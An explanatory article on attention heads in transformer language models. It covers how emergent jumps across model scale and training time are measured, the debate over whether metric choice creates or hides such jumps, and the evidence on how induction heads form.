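# Attention patterns that appear suddenly as language models grow

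## Attention patterns and the meanings of scale

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, computes how much information to take from each earlier piece of text when processing the current one. The units that perform this operation, called attention heads, often follow a regular pattern, such as always attending to the previous word. Researchers have reported that some of these patterns are missing in small models, or early in training, and appear abruptly past a certain scale. Such reports are hard to judge without knowing what a head computes and what "scale" refers to in each case.

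### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A token's list at a given depth is its hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the hidden states as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the channel and adds its result back, so the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

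In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token separately. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much to read from each earlier token and adds the result to the hidden state, independently of the other heads. Without heads, the model could use only the current token to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

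### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key by taking their dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a query or key (64 in the original model). If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance dₖ, and the division brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would otherwise leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

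The softmax turns scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, which another learned matrix maps back into the hidden state. In a language model, the head also masks later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

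Suppose a head with dₖ = 4 is processing "collapsed" in "The old bridge collapsed". A real head would also score "collapsed" against itself, but this example leaves out that score.

| Earlier token | Dot product | Score (divided by √4 = 2) | e to the power of the score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| old | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
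| bridge | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The head then outputs 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (1, 0) = (0.76, 0.33). This is mostly the value of "bridge", with some of the other two mixed in.

Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to attend to something, even when no earlier token is useful. Equal increases in a token's score also produce unequal increases in its weight. If the score of "bridge" rises from 0 to 2, 4 and then 6 while the other two scores stay fixed, its weight rises from 0.21 to 0.67, 0.94 and then 0.99. A steady increase in the score can therefore appear as a steep rise in attention followed by a plateau.

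### What the patterns look like

Researchers usually draw a head's attention weights as a square grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. The causal mask leaves the upper right half empty.

In a previous-token pattern, "cat" attends to "The", "sat" attends to "cat", and so on. This appears on the grid as a line just below the diagonal. The head selects by position, so the content of the tokens makes little difference.

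In a first-token pattern, every token puts most of its attention weight on the opening "The", so the grid shows one bright column at the left edge. The first token is then an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content.

In a copying pattern, the head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's probability. At the second "cat", a copying head might attend to "sat" and make "sat" more likely to come next. On a long repeated passage, the grid shows a stripe parallel to the diagonal, offset by roughly the length of the passage. The best-known case is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, but simpler copying is common. Elhage and colleagues used a summary statistic computed from the weights to judge that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying.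 They also found a small number of mainly positional heads in such models.

The grid shows only where a head attends, which its queries and keys determine. The value and output matrices determine what information the head passes on. These two parts are separable, so two heads with identical grids can move quite different information, or one of them can move almost none.

Depth also matters because a head in the second layer can compute its queries and keys from the outputs of first-layer heads, while a head in the first layer has only the embeddings. In the standard design, this allows attention patterns that a single layer can't produce. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

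### What "scale" can mean

"Scale" can refer to a model's parameter count (how many learned numbers it contains), its number of layers, the number of tokens it was trained on, or its context length (how many tokens it processes at once, which limits how far back a head can attend). These often grow together but can vary independently.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released a family of models for studying such questions. Every model in it saw the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, so training tokens and context length are constant across sizes. Layers and heads are less orderly:

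| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

The 1.0B model has more than twice the parameters of the 410M model but two thirds of its layers and a third of its heads. If a pattern appeared at 410M and 1.4B but not at 1.0B, parameter count would be a poor explanation. Other families don't allow this check. The larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. Depth and parameter count rise together at every step, so a threshold in depth can't be distinguished from a threshold in parameter count.

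Many papers use training compute as a single measure of scale, since it grows with both parameters and tokens. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) did so in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, but warned that no single proxy is adequate. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model Gopher but used similar training compute. They also left training-set size off their charts, because many model families use a fixed number of training examples for every size. Comparing finished models within such a family cannot show the effect of more data.

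### Jumps across sizes and jumps during training

A jump across sizes is an abrupt difference between fully trained models with different parameter counts. It suggests that small models lack something the pattern requires. A jump during training is an abrupt change between nearby checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved partway through its training. This suggests that the pattern is hard to find but forms quickly once found, which could be true of a model of any size.

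The effects of model size and training length are easy to confuse when researchers look only at the end of training. For example, three models of different sizes might each train on 300 billion tokens. A pattern appears suddenly in the large model at 40 billion tokens and in the medium one at 200 billion. It would appear in the small one at 400 billion, but training ends first. Someone who compares the finished models sees a threshold between small and medium. The difference is real, but it comes from the length of training, and training for longer would move the threshold.

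In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices of a training run). They looked for the first checkpoint at which each model correctly continued a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but only some did at smaller sizes, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. Within a run, the ability appeared abruptly, along with relevant attention patterns. Comparing one finished model per size could therefore have placed the threshold at different sizes, depending on the seed. These checkpoints don't show whether the failed runs would have succeeded with more training.

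A jump during training can also be invisible when finished models of different sizes are compared. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models of every size with more than one layer, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For the large models, that window lies within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. The advantage is nearly constant among finished models with two or more layers, so comparing them by size would have missed the jump. The same comparison does show a sharp break between one-layer and two-layer models.

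Abrupt changes with model size and during training can occur together. In Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training. Smaller models largely lacked the effect, but because all the models stopped training at the same step, it is unclear whether the smaller ones were unable to develop it or needed more training. The obvious remedy is to measure across both model size and training time. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) does this for eight Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 18 checkpoints each.

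### Emergent abilities and attention

The word "emergent" entered this discussion largely through Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. On their charts, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, performance jumped at 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 family and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA family. The threshold therefore isn't fixed by the task alone, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data, for instance, might lower it.

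This is a definition about finished models and about what they can do. A claim about attention concerns something inside the model. There is no right answer for a head to give and often no natural chance level; there is an attention weight, averaged over many texts, and a researcher has to decide how much of it counts as "having" the pattern. The researcher must also decide whether to report the strongest head, the average head or the share of heads above some cut-off. The choice interacts with size, since a search for the strongest head has 1,440 candidates in the largest Pythia model and 48 in the 70M one. (Task scores have measurement troubles of their own, and some apparent jumps depend on the metric.)

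An attention pattern can appear without any gain on a task, and a task score can improve because the MLPs changed while the attention heads did not. Linking a pattern to a better score therefore requires intervening on the model.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation disables part of a model, for example by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, to see which behaviour breaks. Patching copies internal values from one run, or one model, into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its internal activations, and inserting some of them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the patched part carries information about the landmark. Ablation is less targeted because it removes everything the part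 contributes, including what both prompts have in common.

Patching from a run that works into one that fails tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Corrupting the head breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. It is not sufficient, because restoring it alone in a run on random words leaves "Peace" missing, and the circuit doesn't produce "Prize".

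Redundancy can cause the opposite error, making a head look much less important than it is. When a researcher ablates one head, backup heads sometimes take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states formally that how well a patch restores a behaviour and how much an ablation damages it are different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions.

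A researcher can replace a head's attention pattern and leave the rest of the head unchanged. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reports doing this in two-layer models without MLPs. He forced a previous-token head to attend only to the previous token, which recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference that ablating the head produced. The simple description of that head therefore captures nearly everything it does that matters for prediction. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, and the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. This is much stronger evidence that a pattern contributes to an ability than the two appearing at about the same time.

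Three questions therefore apply to any report of an attention pattern that appears suddenly. Is the change sudden with respect to parameters, layers, training tokens or context length? Is it still sudden when measured another way? What does the pattern compute, if anything?

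## How measurement can create or hide a jump

Whether a change looks abrupt depends partly on how researchers score it, how finely they sample it and what they plot it against. The same choices can also hide real jumps. Most of the debate has been about task scores, but it also applies to attention patterns, where the softmax and counting heads add complications.

### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many emergent abilities come from the researcher's choice of metric. In their account, models get steadily better at predicting individual tokens as they grow, but this improvement looks like a jump when researchers score the outputs in a way that distorts it or doesn't show it until the model passes some threshold.

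They illustrate this with a simple model in which the loss per token falls as a power law in the parameter count N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with constants c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), which climbs smoothly towards 1. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the success rate is that probability raised to the power L. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives:

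| Accuracy per token | Rate of fully correct answers | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected errors but raises the exact-match rate by only 0.11, while going from 0.80 to 0.90 removes one more and raises the rate by 0.24.

Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 answers about one question in a thousand correctly. On a test of 500 questions, it would score zero about 61 per cent of the time, and a reader might conclude that it lacked the ability.

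Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, performance improved steadily instead. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

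"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, because other model families couldn't be queried. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92 per cent of the cases appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That percentage would mean less if these were also the benchmark's most common metrics. A direct comparison is more convincing. On tasks where the LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

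The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. In small networks that compress and reconstruct images, the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved at model sizes where the task scores were still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was only part of the explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation also applies to these tasks, because multiple-choice grade is discontinuous. On a question with two options, moving the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from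 0 to 1. The average grade over a whole test, however, jumps only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. They do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. They found smooth improvement in GPT-3 across four model sizes, but the largest is 26 times the size of the next, so they could not have seen a sharp change inside that gap. They also studied only the outputs of finished models, so what happens to attention heads or during training remains an open question. They warn that with tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench, a few jumps could arise by chance. A search through hundreds of attention heads carries the same risk.

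### Softmax and counting heads

Attention weights are continuous, so there is no exact-match score to replace. But the softmax can still turn a steady change in scores into a steep rise in attention weight, as in the "bridge" example. Suppose 999 tokens have equal scores, one relevant token scores higher by s, and s grows at a constant rate. The relevant token's attention weight is e^s / (e^s + 999).

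| Score advantage | Weight with 999 competitors | Weight with 99 competitors | Log-odds of the weight with 999 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 36% | −2.9 |
| 7 | 52% | 92% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 96% | over 99% | 3.1 |

The position of the steep part of the curve depends on the number of competitors. The weight passes one half when s equals the natural logarithm of that number, which is 6.9 for 999 competitors and 4.6 for 99. A head can therefore seem to have a pattern in short texts and lack it in long ones. Using the log-odds, ln(w / (1 − w)) for a weight w, removes the distortion. With 999 competitors, the log-odds equal s − 6.9, so they rise by exactly 3 at each step.

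The softmax is part of the model, unlike exact match. A head that gives a token 52 per cent of its attention passes on about ten times as much of that token's value as a head that gives it 5 per cent, so the steep rise is a real change in what the head does, even if the scores behind it changed steadily. Researchers should report the weight to show the head's effect, and look at the scores or the log-odds to tell whether learning accelerated.

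Researchers also introduce distortion when they count the heads whose pattern score exceeds a cut-off. Suppose this score runs from 0 to 100 and, within each model, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Across four models of increasing size, the mean rises evenly from 20 to 38.

| Mean score | Heads above 30 | Heads above 24 | Heads above 30 if the standard deviation is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
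| 20 | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| 26 | 2% | 84% | 31% |
| 32 | 84% | 100% | 60% |
| 38 | 100% | 100% | 84% |

With a cut-off of 30, the share of heads above it jumps from 2 to 84 per cent between the second and third models, although the average score rises by 6 points, as it does at every other step. Lowering the cut-off to 24 moves the jump one model earlier. If scores vary more between heads, the share rises steadily instead. Heads in real models specialise, which widens the spread of scores and should make the jump more gradual, but a reader would need the full distribution of scores, not just the count, to judge this.

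### Gaps and axes

Wide gaps between measurements can make a gradual change look sudden. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion training tokens. A change spread evenly over 40 billion tokens could fall between two of these checkpoints and look instantaneous. Olsson and colleagues observed in-context prediction improve between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a change that would be over before the first of these checkpoints.

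The choice of horizontal axis can also make smooth growth look like a jump. Charts of model size usually have a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold increase the same width. A quantity exactly proportional to parameter count that reaches 100 per cent at 100 billion parameters would be at 0.1 per cent at 100 million, 1 per cent at 1 billion and 10 per cent at 10 billion, so its curve would look flat and then shoot up. Changing what the axis measures can make a jump appear or disappear. Outlier features, a few hidden dimensions with extreme values, seem to emerge abruptly as parameter count grows but increase smoothly as perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) falls.

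Results across finished models may also differ from results within a training run. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), some BIG-Bench tasks showed a breakthrough when plotted against model size, but individual models learned them gradually during training. Scores varied a lot between checkpoints, which limits how precisely the training curves show the pace of learning.

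### Jumps inside a smooth loss

Averaging can hide jumps, just as thresholds can create them. Suppose a newly formed attention head lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand. The average loss falls by only 0.002 nats, too little to notice on a training curve. If hundreds of such heads form at different times, the curve slopes smoothly downwards.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling on this idea. They suppose that predicting text draws on many indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The theory then goes from quanta to a smooth loss in three steps:

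1. A randomly chosen token needs the k-th quantum with probability proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is now a positive constant. Each quantum removes the same amount of loss on the tokens that need it.
2. After a model has learned n quanta, the loss it could still remove comes from all the later ones. Adding up their probabilities gives a total roughly proportional to n^−α.
3. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N. The removable loss therefore falls as N^−α, a smooth power law, although every improvement was a jump.

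For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. Under their theory, doubling a model's number of quanta cuts its reducible loss by only about 6 per cent.

They first tried the idea on an artificial problem. Small networks had to learn 500 subtasks at once. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among a particular three of 100 bits was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell as a power law.

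The theory fitted real text less neatly. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. The theory can explain this by assuming that most tokens depend on several quanta, but that also makes it harder to refute. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also could not rule out that the abrupt drops were noise, because they did not have several seeds for each model size.

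Another test looked for quanta directly by grouping tokens whose losses would push the model's parameters in similar directions. If the theory holds, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the scaling exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The theory shows that a smooth loss is compatible with many hidden jumps, but it doesn't establish that such jumps occur in language models.

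Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for such jumps without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each token separately and divides each change in that loss among the directions in which the model's parameters moved. Each direction's share is mainly the slope of the token's loss along it multiplied by how far the parameters moved along it between two checkpoints, plus a correction for curvature. The researchers choose directions in which the total loss curves most sharply, then group tokens whose losses along the same direction change in similar ways during training.

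The researchers validated POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digit's position in the answer, but not whether the digit required a carry. In the group with the highest share of carries, 51 per cent of the tokens involved one, compared with 97 per cent when the tokens were grouped using POLCA. About 36 per cent of POLCA's groups showed a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

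Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Many groups corresponded to grammatical constructions, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their losses changed suddenly along particular directions while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. This is more direct evidence of hidden jumps than a power law, but it comes from small models, and the researchers chose the final English labels partly by hand. A sudden change along one direction also doesn't show whether an attention head or an MLP caused it.

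Testing skills separately can sometimes reveal jumps that the overall training loss hides. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. Different grammatical phenomena improved at different checkpoints while the training loss fell smoothly. For most of them, the log-probability gap between the two versions generally grew over the same interval as accuracy, so discontinuous scoring alone can't explain the transitions.

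### Thresholds on continuous metrics

Du and colleagues challenged the metric argument with more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Two of these four, MMLU and C-Eval, consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two of math word problems.

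To test whether discontinuous scoring caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability also began to improve at the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement did not reflect progress on the task. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, a model that always puts 100 per cent on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25 per cent gets 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing, and their models beat it only after crossing the threshold.

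Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the rescoring of LaMDA. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, in which case only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. They also criticise the use of perplexity on correct answers in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, since the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers can rise together. A continuous metric can thus hide a threshold if it responds to changes unrelated to the ability being measured.

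The result is good evidence that discontinuous scoring does not cause every threshold. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because performance rose gradually from the level of guessing once the loss fell below 2.2. The 28 smaller models with shorter training runs stayed close to guessing on all four benchmarks, so the rise is visible in only three long runs, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it can't be applied to other model families.

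A loss threshold helps connect jumps across model sizes with jumps during training. Loss falls as models grow and as they train longer. If an ability requires loss below a certain level, it will appear at some parameter count among models trained on the same number of tokens, and at some token count within a single run.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) answers the metric argument differently, reporting simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures are not independent, since one change in the words a model produces could affect several of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that metric choice explains only some reported cases. Researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on individual examples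 and in internal representations during single training runs. The review leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

### Checks for a reported jump

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing claims of emergence with different metrics, subsets of data and prompts, and looking for a mechanism behind the change. For an attention pattern, this suggests the following checks:

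- Rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric, and work out what a model that only guesses would score on it. For attention weights, plot the log-odds as well.
- Show the full distribution of scores across heads, and see whether the jump moves when the cut-off does.
- Keep the context length fixed when comparing models or checkpoints.
- Measure more checkpoints or model sizes inside the apparent jump, and plot the results against parameters, training tokens and loss.
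- Repeat the training with several seeds.
- Examine individual tokens or types of text, since an average can hide a change that affects only a few of them.
- Ablate or patch the pattern to find out whether the model's predictions depend on it.

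## Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-documented attention pattern that appears abruptly. They appear early in training, in very small models as well as large ones, and the only clear size threshold is between one attention layer and two.

### The two-step mechanism

An induction head completes repeated sequences. Given "Ada Lovelace met Ada", it makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, and the two work together as follows:

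1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the hidden state. The hidden state of "Lovelace" now carries a mark for "Ada".
2. In the later layer, the induction head processes the second "Ada". Its query matches keys that carry a mark for "Ada", so it puts most of its attention weight on "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" into the hidden state of the second "Ada", which raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

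| Position | Token | Mark from the earlier head | Matches the query for "Ada"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none | no |
| 2 | Lovelace | Ada | yes |
| 3 | met | Lovelace | no |
| 4 | Ada | met | no |

Olsson and colleagues point out that the identity of "Lovelace" has almost no influence on where the head attends and matters only for what it copies. The rule therefore works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

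A single standard head can't do this. It computes each attention score from the current token and the attended token, and the embedding of "Lovelace" contains no information about the "Ada" before it. Some models seem to use a different method, which also takes two layers. In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position, and that the induction head then attends to the position after it.

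Some heads in large models apply the rule more loosely. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps with translation by attending to the word in the original sentence that should be translated next. Another head matched lines by category. Each line in the test paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories. When the model had to supply the number, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. Both heads also followed the literal rule on repeated random tokens.

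Even in small models, the literal rule doesn't describe everything an induction head does. Adam Scherlis reports in his comment on the paper that he replaced an induction head's attention with a simple imitation that attended only to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65 per cent of the loss difference that ablating the head caused. Including matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10 per cent.

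### The prefix-matching score

Researchers look for induction heads with the prefix-matching score, the average attention weight that a head gives to the token an induction head should attend to. They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head might find the right token just by looking for a plausible continuation. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write a sequence of n random tokens twice in a row and compute

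score = (1/n) × the sum of α(i, i − n + 1) for i from n + 1 to 2n

where α(i, j) is the attention weight that token i gives token j. With n = 50, token 51 is a copy of token 1, so it should attend to token 2. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far scores about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, repeated four times, and averaged the score over ten such texts.

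Attention weights don't show what a head passes on, so Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the score of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores but lowered the attended token's score. Counting heads by prefix matching alone would include them.

The abrupt change during training appears in other measures too. In a model with 125 million parameters, Aoyama and colleagues also tracked how much the heads raised the correct token's score, where that token ranked among the model's predictions, and how often it ranked first. All four measures changed abruptly at about the same time, though the share of first-place predictions, which doesn't count improvements at lower ranks, rose slightly later.

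### The change during training

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models over one training run each. These included small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and larger models of up to 13 billion parameters. In all models with at least two layers, induction heads formed in the same narrow window as a jump in the in-context learning score, their measure of how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th.

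The timing of the window varies. Olsson and colleagues place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but at 1 to 3 billion in their details on the small models. Aoyama and colleagues cite a range of 64 million to 2 billion tokens from other training runs, and find that the timing depends on batch size and context length but not on model size.

The change is also visible as a bump in the training loss, a short stretch in which the loss falls faster than just before or after. The curve steadily flattens during the rest of training. Most new skills are too narrow to show up in the average loss, but induction heads do because they help wherever text repeats itself, which is common.

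Olsson and colleagues examined the losses on individual tokens in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursley" occurs repeatedly. During the window, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after seeing it earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect this mistake from a head that copies whatever followed the current token last time.

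After the window, the in-context learning score stayed roughly constant and was about the same in small and large models, although larger models predict every token better. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so it largely cancels out of the score. Calculating the score from other token positions made little difference.

The score isn't constant in every training run, however. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found that in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, the score fell later in training because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of late ones. The score can therefore fall while predictions improve throughout the text.

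The evidence for an abrupt change is much better for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each small model about every 50 million tokens, so around 40 checkpoints fall within the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. For the larger models, each checkpoint came after twice as many training steps as the one before. One checkpoint comes at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next, for most of these models, at about 4.3 billion. Most of the change could happen between those two checkpoints, so the larger models confirm roughly when it occurs but give little evidence of how abrupt it is.

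The training schedule is a possible complication. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change that matched the window, but the learning rate of the small models was still increasing during the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the window. Small models trained only on books, instead of on a mixture of web pages, books and code, showed the same kind of change.

### Whether induction heads cause the improvement

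Two things that appear together might have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that even a one-layer model could have induction heads. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key of the preceding token:

new keyⱼ = a × keyⱼ + (1 − a) × keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of a, between 0 and 1. If a is close to 0, the key of "Lovelace" is almost the key of "Ada", so the head can find "Lovelace" without an earlier head. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't show the improvement because they lack access to the preceding token, though other mechanisms could also use that access.

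Olsson and colleagues also ablated individual heads, more than 50,000 times in total. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context advantage came from induction heads. In models with MLPs, the result is harder to interpret, because removing a head also changes what the MLPs receive. They didn't run these ablations on the larger models, where the cost would have been much higher. They graded their evidence accordingly:

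| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper's main alternative explanation is that models learn to combine heads from different layers during this window. Induction heads would then form alongside other two-layer mechanisms, and large models have more heads available for those mechanisms.

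*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a two-layer model whose loss suddenly dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed. After the drop, removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the model's output, while keeping everything the second layer had received from them, lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. By this point, the first-layer heads mattered because of what they supplied to the induction heads, though earlier in training they had also contributed directly to the output.

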